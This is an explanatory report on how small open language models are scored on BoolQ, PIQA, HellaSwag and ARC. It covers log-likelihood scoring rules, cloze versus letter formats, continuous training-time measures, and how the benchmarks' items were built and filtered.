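# Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Benchmark Scores in the Evaluation of Small Open Language Models

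## What is compared when one small open model is said to beat another?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Small models have roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, and many can run on a laptop or a single graphics card. A model is open if anyone can download its weights.

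Developers of small open models usually support their claims with a table showing the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on tests such as BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag or ARC. If the new model scores higher, the developers write that it outperforms its rivals. To judge that claim, a reader also needs to know how the testers presented the questions, how they extracted the model's answers, and whether the model had been trained on the same test beforehand.

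Most models in these tables are base models, which have learned to predict text and have had no training in following instructions. Testers usually get an answer from a base model by calculating how probable each option is under the model. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given the question and the tokens before it:

log P(answer | question) = log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

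If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, its log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.05, or about −3.0. The option with the highest log-likelihood, usually after some adjustment for length, counts as the model's choice.

Perplexity is computed from the same probabilities but needs no questions. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token over a long text, so a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, reports that the model had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, a text collection older than the modern internet. The previous best for a model with no training on that collection was 35.8. That is a large improvement, but it is hard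 to say what a model with a perplexity of 20.5 can do. Accuracy on science questions seems easier to interpret.

The prompt is the text a tester gives the model. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the question, perhaps with a short instruction, but no solved examples. Few-shot testing adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, here usually on the benchmark's own training questions.

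LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### The five tests

BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. One question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the paragraph, the ice hockey team reached the finals once and lost to Pittsburgh, so the answer is no.

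To build PIQA, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write a practical goal, a way to reach it, and a similar way that fails. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, the solution that works is to blow into a trash bag and close it with a rubber band. The solution that fails only replaces "trash bag" with "tin can".

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a passage. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took passages from video captions and how-to articles and combined each real ending with three written by a language model. One item, reprinted in *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026), is labelled "Roof shingle removal" and begins with a man sitting on a roof. In the four endings, he wraps a pair of skis, rips "level tiles" off, holds a Rubik's cube, or starts pulling up roofing. The last is correct, though a human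 reader might hesitate over the tiles.

ARC is a set of 7,787 science questions from school exams, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, split it in two using two simple programs, one that searched a large body of web text and one that counted which words tend to occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong form ARC-Challenge, and the rest form ARC-Easy. A question about what a barometer measures is in the easy set because plenty of web sentences link barometers with air pressure. A question in the challenge set asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. No web sentence states the answer, luster, and the word "mineral" turns up unusually often near "hardness", which is a wrong option.

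| Dataset | Form of the question | Options | Training items | Items in the usual test | Accuracy without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a given paragraph | 2 | about 9,400 | 3,270 (validation set) | 50% by chance; 62.2% by always answering "yes" |
| PIQA | Practical goal with two solutions | 2 | 16,113 | 1,838 (validation set) | 50% by chance |
| HellaSwag | Passage with four endings | 4 | 39,905 | 10,042 (validation set) | 25% by chance |
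| ARC-Easy | School science question | 4, rarely 3 or 5 | 2,251 | 2,376 (test set) | about 25% by chance |
| ARC-Challenge | School science question that two simple programs got wrong | 4, rarely 3 or 5 | 1,119 | 1,172 (test set) | about 25% by chance |

The validation sets appear here because testers use them when a benchmark's creators have not published the test answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, follows this practice for BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag.

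How good a score is depends on the test's baseline, shown in the last column of the table. A score of 65% is 40 points above guessing on HellaSwag, but less than three points above a program that always answers "yes" on BoolQ. Model announcements often average scores over several tests, which counts a point on each test equally despite this difference.

### From fine-tuned records to zero-shot tables

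All five datasets came with training questions because their creators expected models to train on them before the test. Bisk and colleagues' procedure for PIQA was typical. They gave the model the goal with one solution at a time, added an output layer that turned the model's internal state into a single score, and trained the whole network to score the correct solution higher. Some settings left accuracy near chance, so they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, and reported the best setting.

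The models of that time were small even by this report's standards. RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, scored 77.1% on PIQA after fine-tuning, compared with 94.9% for humans. BERT, with 340 million, scored 76.7% on BoolQ, where human annotators score about 90%. On HellaSwag, a test designed specifically to be hard for it, BERT scored 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for humans. The neural models that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge did no better than guessing.

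Testing without fine-tuning was an afterthought. Clark, Lee and colleagues mention in the caption of their results table that they also used pre-trained models directly. The paper omits those scores because none of the models beat the majority baseline. Zellers and colleagues do use the term "zero-shot" in the HellaSwag paper, but for test items on activities missing from the training set, and the models that answered those items had been fine-tuned like all the others.

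GPT-3 changed the practice of fine-tuning a model for each benchmark. Brown and colleagues objected that fine-tuning needs thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and that a fine-tuned model can exploit accidental patterns in its training questions, so that its score exaggerates its ability at the underlying task. They also pointed out that people can usually start a new task from a brief instruction or an example or two. They therefore tested GPT-3 without changing its weights, giving it no examples, one example or several, and compared the results with the best fine-tuned scores of the time. They acknowledged that zero-shot testing is "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a human may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what form the answer should take.

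| Dataset | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, few-shot (number of examples) | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 (32) | 91.0 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.3 (50) | 79.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 (20) | 85.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 (50) | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 (50) | 78.5 |

GPT-3's scores for the first three datasets in the table are from validation sets. On the hidden test sets its few-shot scores were 76.4% for BoolQ and 82.8% for PIQA.

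Fine-tuned models kept the record on four of the five tests, and on ARC-Challenge they led by 25 points or more. GPT-3 passed the record only on PIQA, where its zero-shot score was less than two points higher. Brown and colleagues marked that result with an asterisk because their checks had flagged a possible overlap between the test and GPT-3's training data. The fine-tuned models were also far smaller. The previous PIQA record belonged to a version of RoBERTa with about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

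The BoolQ row is the strangest. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 60.5%, below the 62.2% earned by always answering "yes". A single solved example added 16 points. GPT-3 could probably already answer many of the questions, but the bare prompt did not bring out that ability, since one example is unlikely to have taught it to read Wikipedia paragraphs. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that solved examples also raise a still larger model's BoolQ scores considerably, but do little for its scores on another reading test.

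Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3. On BoolQ, the version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 67.1% zero-shot, well ahead of the full model's 60.5%. With 32 examples in the prompt, the full model led by 77.5% to 70.3%. A table with only the zero-shot scores would have been accurate, but it would have shown a small model beating one 65 times its size.

### The LLaMA template

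*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper accompanying Meta's release of a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, gave the zero-shot table its usual form. It reported scores on eight tests, given without examples: the five above, plus SIQA (social situations), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two candidates) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The table omitted the column of fine-tuned records that Brown and colleagues had printed, so readers can compare base models with one another but can't see how far any of them is from what training on the task would achieve.

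Touvron and colleagues ran their own models and copied the rivals' scores from the rivals' papers, leaving a cell empty where a paper had not reported a test. The abstract states that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperforms GPT-3 "on most benchmarks", and it does win five of the seven tests, out of these eight, that both papers report. GPT-3 wins on PIQA and OpenBookQA. LLaMA's leads vary widely in size. On HellaSwag the lead is 0.3 points, about 30 questions out of 10,042. On BoolQ it is 17.6 points, measured against GPT-3's zero-shot score of 60.5%. Against GPT-3's few-shot score of 77.5%, LLaMA's 78.1% would be a near tie. The two papers also adjusted log-likelihoods for answer length differently, which affects the ARC columns among others.

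None of this makes the LLaMA result empty. A fairer opponent for the smallest LLaMA is the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, which is the same size. Touvron and colleagues left it out of their table, though Brown and colleagues had published its scores. LLaMA-7B leads it on all five tests:

| Dataset | GPT-3 6.7B, zero-shot | LLaMA-7B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.4 | 76.5 |
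| PIQA | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.4 | 47.6 |

Most of these gaps are too wide for scoring details alone to explain. LLaMA-7B was also trained on about a trillion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3, so the comparison shows that LLaMA-7B is better on these tests but not which part of its design or training is responsible.

Many later releases followed the pattern. Gu and colleagues call multiple-choice tests the most common kind of benchmark for base models, and cite the papers or documentation for Llama 2, Mistral 7B, OLMo and Llama 3. They explain that small base models do so poorly at writing code, working through mathematics or producing long answers that those tests are of little use for telling which model is better, while multiple-choice questions give a usable signal much earlier.

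### Two kinds of score

A zero-shot score describes a model as released, under one protocol, which includes the wording of the prompt and the rule for turning probabilities into a choice. The same weights can score differently under another protocol, as GPT-3 does on BoolQ. A fine-tuned score describes what the model reaches after a stated amount of training, and a report of that score has to state the training data as well as the method. With the same starting model and the same BoolQ training questions, BERT's test accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.4% when Clark, Lee and colleagues first trained it on a large set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other.

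Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores can differ greatly for a small model. Sood and Savelka tested Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on HellaSwag. Zero-shot, it scored 36.3% when they compared the log-likelihoods of the endings, and 25.6%, which is about chance, when they listed the endings in the prompt and had the model pick a letter. After LoRA fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training questions, with a new output layer that scored each ending, it reached 81.0%. A table could report any of these three figures as Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on HellaSwag. Compared with a rival that scored 60% zero-shot, Qwen3-0.6B would be well behind if the table used either of its zero-shot scores, but well ahead if it used the fine-tuned score.

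## How are a base model's probabilities turned into a zero-shot accuracy?

Sood and Savelka got two zero-shot scores for Qwen3-0.6B on HellaSwag because they turned its probabilities into answers in two ways. Other ways exist, and papers often don't mention which one the testers used.

Many testers compute accuracy with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI. Its maintainers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, described the full computation in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), because until then researchers had mostly learned it from one another. An ARC-Easy item that Gu and colleagues use as an illustration shows how it works. The question is what Earth's core mainly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

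1. The tester writes a prompt: the word "Question:", the question itself and, on a new line, "Answer:".
2. The program appends the first option, "basalt", and feeds the whole text to the model in one pass. This yields the probability of each token in the option, given all the text before it.
3. The program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens. It ignores the tokens of the question, which are the same for all four options.
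4. It does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz".
5. It may then adjust each sum for the length of the option, or for how likely the option is without the question.
6. The option with the highest result counts as the model's answer. The item scores 1 if that option is iron and 0 otherwise.
7. The accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros over all items.

Scoring the whole ARC-Easy test this way takes about 9,500 short passes, and the model never writes any text. If a small base model continued the prompt freely, it might produce another exam question or a paragraph about volcanoes, and the tester would have to search that text for an answer. Log-likelihoods avoid this problem, and Biderman and colleagues consider them particularly useful for small models and for models without instruction training. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), a study of the HellaSwag benchmark's validity, also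 favors them for small models, arguing that prompting for an answer underestimates what such models can do.

The evaluation must also specify whether the space before "iron" belongs to the prompt or the option. Most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without one. If the prompt ends in a stray space, the model has to continue a kind of sequence that was rare in its training text. The harness therefore moves the space from the prompt into the option. Gu and colleagues also point out that when two options have nearly equal scores, the type of graphics card can determine which scores higher, because machines differ slightly in their arithmetic.

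### Four scoring rules

The adjustment in step 5 is there because of the way log-likelihoods add up. Every token has a probability below 1 and therefore a negative logarithm, so each extra token lowers the sum. Without an adjustment, an answer of three words has an advantage over an answer of fifteen. EleutherAI's note *Multiple choice normalization* sets out the usual rules. With *a* for the answer and *q* for the question, they are:

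raw score = log P(a | q)

per-token score = log P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a

per-character score = log P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a (or, in the per-byte version, number of bytes)

mutual-information score = log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:")

An answer option's raw score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly that option. This score favours shorter options, but it needs no correction when all options have the same length.

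Dividing an option's log-probability by its number of tokens gives an average per token, which removes the automatic penalty for length. Brown and colleagues used this rule for most of GPT-3's tests. EleutherAI left it out of the harness because the result depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models assign the same probability to every possible string, but one tokenizer keeps "photosynthesis" whole and the other cuts it into four pieces. Their top-scoring answers could differ. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the score only has to rank the options of one question for one model, and a model's tokenizer is fixed. EleutherAI's objection seems stronger when the aim is to compare two models. The choice matters little in practice if the options are fairly long or similar in length.

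Dividing an option's log-probability by its length in characters or bytes avoids dependence on the tokenizer, and Touvron and colleagues made the per-character score their default for LLaMA. However, *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that this division often replaces the bias toward short answers with a bias toward long ones. A likely reason is that the end of a long answer is easier to predict than its beginning. After "the process by which plants turn sunlight into", the word "energy" barely lowers the log-probability, but its letters still increase the divisor. Oostermeijer proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which starts from an explicit assumption about how probable each answer length is and computes each option's probability from that. It needs no extra passes through the model, and it had less length bias than either of the usual rules across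 the benchmarks in the study.

The mutual-information score corrects for how likely an answer is whatever the question, rather than for its length. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model gives "Whirlpool bath" a low probability compared with "Bathtub", even where it is correct, because people seldom write it. The score takes the answer's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability after a bare "Answer:", which leaves only the question's contribution. This requires a second pass for each option. Brown and colleagues used this rule for GPT-3 on ARC and OpenBookQA and, as EleutherAI observes, gave no reason for choosing those tests except that it improved the results. Touvron and colleagues kept to the per-character score on ARC, which accounts for the difference in scoring in the ARC columns of the LLaMA table.

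An invented item with three options shows how far the rules can disagree. The highest score in each scoring column is in bold.

| Option | Raw score (log-likelihood) | Characters | Per-character score | Log-probability without the question | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **−4** | 8 | −0.50 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −9 | 30 | **−0.30** | −8 | −1.0 |
| C | −7 | 16 | −0.44 | −10 | **+3.0** |

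Raw scoring picks A, per-character scoring picks B and mutual information picks C. Option A is a short, common phrase, but the question multiplies its probability by about 0.6. Option B's length helps it under per-character scoring. Option C is improbable in general, but the question makes it about 20 times more probable (e³ ≈ 20). If C is the correct answer, the model gets the item right under mutual information and wrong under the other two rules, even though its probabilities are the same in all three cases.

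Mutual information isolates the effect of the question, but it doesn't give the highest accuracy on every test. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models under all four rules. The per-character score gave the highest accuracy for every model on HellaSwag and for 13 of the 15 on ARC-Easy, while mutual information did best for 10 of the 15 on ARC-Challenge. Their proposed standard, OLMES, therefore sets a rule for each test: mutual information for ARC-Challenge, the per-character score for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA, and the raw score for BoolQ. One objection is that these rules were chosen partly by the accuracy they yield, and a higher score isn't necessarily a truer one. But fixing the rule in advance at least prevents each developer from choosing the one that gives its own model the highest score.

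### The acc and acc_norm columns

Results from EleutherAI's harness usually include two accuracies per test, called acc and acc_norm. According to the lm-evaluation-harness documentation page *Metrics*, the model's answer under acc is the option with the highest raw log-likelihood, and under acc_norm it is the option with the highest log-likelihood per character. On the invented item, the answer would be A under acc and B under acc_norm. Both accuracies come from the same passes through the model, so a developer can see both without running the model again and report the higher one. A table that gives "ARC-Challenge, zero-shot" without naming the metric is therefore incomplete.

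Older descriptions, including those by EleutherAI and by Biderman and colleagues, define acc_norm as a score per byte. The current code divides by the number of characters, and a separate metric, acc_bytes, divides by the number of bytes. The two are identical for plain English text, where each character is one byte. In the usual encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character takes three, so the difference can matter for tests in other languages.

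lm-evaluation-harness also uses the name acc for a stricter test, on tasks that have a single correct continuation and no wrong options to compare it with. It counts an item as correct only if each token of the correct continuation was the most probable token at its position. These tasks have no guessing baseline like the 25% on HellaSwag.

### One question in three formulations

So far the model has seen the question and one option at a time. This is the cloze formulation, which Brown and colleagues introduced for GPT-3. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also describe a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options but the program scores their full text. For the question about Earth's core, the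 three look like this:

| Formulation | Text in the prompt | Continuations that the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | basalt; iron; magma; quartz |
| Multiple-choice | The question, then "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma" and "D. quartz" on separate lines, then "Answer:" | A; B; C; D |
| Hybrid | The question, then the four materials as a list without letters, then "Answer:" | basalt; iron; magma; quartz |

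The name "hybrid" is not quite settled. Biderman and colleagues use it for a version that keeps the letters in the prompt but scores the text of the answers.

Some tests need small changes to the template. The HellaSwag cloze prompt is just the passage, without "Question:" or "Answer:", so the task is ordinary text prediction. For WinoGrande, the program puts each of the two candidates into the blank and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. Those words are the same for both candidates, so adjusting for length doesn't change the choice.

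Scoring by letter removes the length problem, since each letter is one token, but the model must now read all the options, choose one, keep track of its letter, and predict that letter. The letter B is connected with iron only because the two share a line in the prompt. Many small base models cannot do this. When Gu and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on ARC-Easy, it scored 63.4% in the cloze formulation and 24.0% by letter. OLMo-1B, a similar-sized model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 68.3% and 25.4%. The letter scores are close to chance, which is about 25%, even though the prompts contained five solved examples. A model that doesn't follow the format may prefer one letter throughout, which earns roughly the chance score because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

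Size alone doesn't explain the failure. StableLM2-1.6B, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 69.6% by letter on the same test. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, scored 26.5% by letter and 72.4% in the cloze formulation when Biderman and colleagues tested it without examples. They looked at GPT-NeoX-20B's responses to the lettered prompts and found that it didn't follow the format. They remark that if letters had been the standard in 2020, researchers might well have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

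Models seem to learn the letter format during training, some time after they begin to acquire the knowledge. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Early in training, its cloze score rose while its letter score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, the letter score began to climb, and it ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. The threshold will differ for other models and training data, but a trial run that stops at 100 billion tokens may well end before the model can answer by letter.

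The cloze formulation handles some questions poorly because the prompt leaves out the answer options. If an examiner replaces "iron" in the list of materials with "none of the above", that option is correct. If the examiner replaces "quartz" instead, the same option is wrong, because iron is still on the list. The prompt is identical in both cases, so the model assigns "none of the above" the same log-likelihood, and neither more training nor a different scoring rule can fix this. Questions that ask for the best or the largest of several things have a milder version of the problem. A strong model can therefore miss questions that it would have answered correctly if the prompt had included the options.

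OLMES runs both formulations and keeps the higher score for each model and test. A weak model then gets a cloze score and a strong one usually gets a letter score. The higher score is a defensible estimate of what each model can do on the test, but two numbers in the same column can come from different procedures, so the table in the OLMES paper marks the letter scores. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, however, nearly all of the strong models still do better in the cloze formulation, probably because choosing a natural continuation is what a language model does anyway.

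### How testers score BoolQ

For BoolQ, the prompt contains the Wikipedia paragraph, the question and "Answer:". The program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each answer is a single token, so one pass through the model gives both probabilities, and length doesn't favor either answer.

Applying the per-character score here would introduce a bias instead of removing one. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.35 and "yes" a probability of 0.30. The log-likelihoods are −1.05 and −1.20, so "no" should win. Dividing by the number of letters, two for "no" and three for "yes", changes the scores to −0.52 and −0.40, and "yes" wins because it is longer. Some models score slightly higher on BoolQ with this rule, which Gu and colleagues call an accidental side effect. Most BoolQ answers are "yes", so a bias toward "yes" can easily raise accuracy.

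The case for mutual information is stronger, since it would offset a model's general preference for one of the two words. Gu and colleagues reject it because they think a model should be able to produce such common words without help, and because their five solved examples show the model which words to use. The second reason doesn't apply to zero-shot testing, where the prompt may not indicate that the answer is yes or no. The model may then put most of its probability on words like "The" or "According", and the program decides the item by comparing the small probabilities left for "yes" and "no". A model that favors "yes" for every paragraph gets 62.2% without using the paragraph, and one that always favors "no" gets 37.8%. Such a bias may explain why GPT-3 scored below the majority baseline without examples.

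### Continuous measures for small models

Accuracy records only which option came first. During training, the probability of the right answer can rise for a long time before it overtakes the best wrong one, and accuracy shows none of that progress. Developers of small models therefore also track measures that change with every change in the probabilities. Three of them, all for the right answer, are:

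answer probability = P(right answer | q)

share among the options = P(right answer | q) ÷ sum of P(option | q) over all options

bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer | q) ÷ number of bytes in the right answer

A lower bits-per-byte score is better. The metric is closely related to perplexity, but it is measured per byte instead of per token, so researchers can use it to compare models with different tokenizers.

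Suppose C is the correct answer in the invented item above, and further training raises its log-likelihood from −7 to −5 without changing those of A and B.

| Measure for option C | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under raw scoring? | no | no |
| Answer probability | 0.0009 | 0.0067 |
| Share among the options | 4.7% | 26.8% |
| Bits per byte | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The model has become seven times more likely to give the right answer, and its accuracy on the item is still zero.

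Something similar may explain a result in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* by Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), which compares an 82-million-parameter model of a new design with a conventional model of 103 million. The new model was clearly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 36.6 against 26.9, but the two models' zero-shot benchmark scores were close. The new design may make up on the benchmarks for what it loses in predicting text, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to separate two models this small. The close scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

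Qian and colleagues systematically tested which measures are most informative at small scale. They evaluated 26 models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, at 11 points during training. They considered an evaluation setup good if its scores rose during training, were well above chance relative to the noise, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better by these criteria.

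| Option | Win rate, models with 2 billion parameters | Win rate, three models with 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability as the measure | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy as the measure | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |

For the 2-billion-parameter models, accuracy did worse than the alternatives in almost every comparison. Accuracy and the lettered format both closed much of the gap with the larger models, though three models are a small sample to generalize from. Prompts with five solved examples also beat zero-shot prompts in 70% of the comparisons at 2 billion parameters. At that size, mutual information did well at raising scores clearly above chance, but its scores rose less steadily with training than those under the other rules.

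These criteria favour answer probability to some extent because training works by raising the probability of text, so the probability of a correct answer naturally rises more steadily than the number of questions a model gets right. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can do well on all three criteria and still measure something narrow. Their result is a good reason to use answer probability to choose between training runs, but it doesn't make answer probability a better measure of what a finished model can do.

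The Allen Institute for AI built this distinction into its testing of Olmo 3, its open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It had to choose training data long before the final models existed, so it used trial models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that accuracy at that scale is often no better than chance, so it cannot show which of two data mixtures is better. The institute therefore created OlmoBaseEval, a collection of benchmarks with one suite, Base Main, for large models and another, Base Easy, for models trained with little compute.

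Base Easy uses the Base Main tasks that have a known right answer or an answer written by a person, and measures bits per byte on that answer. A 1-billion-parameter model may solve none of the problems in a mathematics set but still assign some probability to the written solutions, so bits per byte can show whether one data mixture makes those solutions easier to predict than another. To learn which tests are informative at which scale, the developers evaluated 25 small models from an earlier scaling study and 70 open models from other groups, with training budgets ranging from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They also grouped tests that rank models similarly, so that they could base decisions about data on an average for an area such as code rather than on one benchmark. When a test was too noisy, they used more of its questions, moved it out of the average or dropped it.

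Bits per byte on the right answer ignores the wrong answers. A model that gets better at English in general will assign higher probability to the correct HellaSwag ending, but also to the three false ones, so the measure would improve even if the model could tell them apart no better than before. Bits per byte can therefore stand in for accuracy only to the extent that the two improve together as models grow, which the developers' scaling analysis was meant to check. For the finished 7-billion-parameter model, they went back to reporting accuracy, scoring the answer letters on ARC and PIQA and the text of the endings on HellaSwag.

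## What does a zero-shot score on these benchmarks measure?

A model gets a zero-shot item right when it scores the correct option above the others, for whatever reason. The benchmarks are meant to test common sense, scientific knowledge or reading comprehension. How well a model can score without these abilities depends on where the wrong options came from and which items were removed when the benchmark was built.

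### How the creators wrote and filtered the items

Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag to replace an earlier test, SWAG, on which BERT had come close to human accuracy. SWAG has the same format, and for both tests the researchers kept only those wrong endings that were hard to recognize as machine-written. This selection is called adversarial filtering. For HellaSwag it worked as follows:

1. GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, wrote a large supply of endings for each passage.
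2. The researchers split the items at random and trained BERT on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, they replaced the generated endings that BERT recognized easily with others from the supply.
4. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
5. Crowd workers then saw each real ending among five generated ones, and the researchers replaced generated endings that the workers found realistic.

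The last step mattered most for the video captions, where it raised human accuracy from 60% to 94%. The overall human figure of 95.6% comes from majority votes among five workers, so a single worker would probably score lower.

Adversarial filtering only removes the clues that the filtering model can find. *SWAG* (2018) was filtered with four small classifiers that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its use of the 100 most common words. Their accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance, but BERT could still spot the machine-written endings. HellaSwag has the same weakness. When Zellers and colleagues filtered how-to items against a small version of BERT, a version with three times as many parameters reached 63% on them. They expected HellaSwag to become too easy for better models, and recommended using newer models to build a new test when that happened. Developers were still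 reporting HellaSwag scores in 2025, including for Olmo 3.

Crowd workers wrote PIQA's wrong answers. Bisk and colleagues showed them pages from Instructables, a website of craft and repair instructions, because workers without a prompt kept thinking of familiar objects such as forks and hammers. In about 60% of the items, the correct and incorrect solutions differ by only one or two words. Other workers checked the items, and the researchers dropped items with low agreement.

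They then ran a filter called AFLite. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 items and used it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. They trained simple classifiers on random subsets to predict the right solution from those numbers, and discarded the items that were easy to predict. Right and wrong solutions both average 21.3 words, so length is of very little help in telling them apart. The human accuracy of 94.9% is again based on a majority vote, among workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task.

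BoolQ has no adversarial filter. Clark, Lee and colleagues wanted questions from people who didn't know the answer, so they took Google searches that began with words like "is", "did" or "can" and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. Annotators discarded unclear questions, looked for a paragraph that answered each remaining one, and marked the answer as yes or no. The paragraph directly states or denies what the question asks in fewer than 40% of the items, and the rest require an inference. For example, one question is whether a television series was filmed in the White House, and the paragraph only mentions filming in Toronto.

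The 90% human accuracy on BoolQ measures the quality of the labels. Three of BoolQ's authors labelled 110 items, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with the annotators' answers. Of the 11 mismatches, five were annotator errors and six were debatable. A model that scores 91% agrees with the labels slightly more often than the authors did, but this doesn't show that it is better than a human reader.

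ARC's questions, including the wrong options, come from real exams. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues used two programs to separate the hard ones. The retrieval program combined the question with each option, searched 50 billion tokens of web text, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The association program took phrases *x* from the question and *y* from the option and computed their pointwise mutual information:

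PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the two phrases occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The program chose the option with the highest average over all pairs. The ARC paper doesn't report human accuracy.

The association program, which counts neighbouring words, scores 77.8% on ARC-Easy, more than LLaMA-7B's zero-shot 72.8%. The comparison favours the program because ARC-Easy contains only school science questions that at least one of the two programs answered correctly. Pooling the two test sets removes this advantage, and the program then scores about 53%. Pythia-1B, a weak 1-billion-parameter model, would also score about 53%, based on the five-shot scores of 63.4% and 31.4% that Gu and colleagues report for the two sets.

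On ARC-Challenge the association program scores 2%. Because of the filter, word association now usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that relied on it would score well below the guessing rate of 25%. The questions aren't necessarily obscure, though. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, found that a text collection released with ARC often contains enough to answer them, even though a simple search returns irrelevant sentences.

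### How many answers survive without the question?

If a benchmark tests whether a model can connect a question with its answer, removing the question should reduce accuracy to chance. Zellers and colleagues tried this on SWAG to find out why BERT did so well. BERT scored 86.7% when fine-tuned on the full input and 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. Scrambling the words of each ending but keeping the context lowered its accuracy by less than 10 points. With scrambled endings and no context, it still scored 60.4%. BERT had mainly learned to distinguish human-written endings from machine-generated ones by their style.

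A zero-shot model has had no such training, but it assigns higher probability to natural text than to clumsy text, which has a similar effect on HellaSwag. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a revised version of *What the HellaSwag?*. When they removed the passage and the activity label, leaving only the four endings to score, the models chose the same ending 68% of the time on average.

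| Model | HellaSwag accuracy | Accuracy without the passage | Choices that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45% | about 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | about 47% | 69% |
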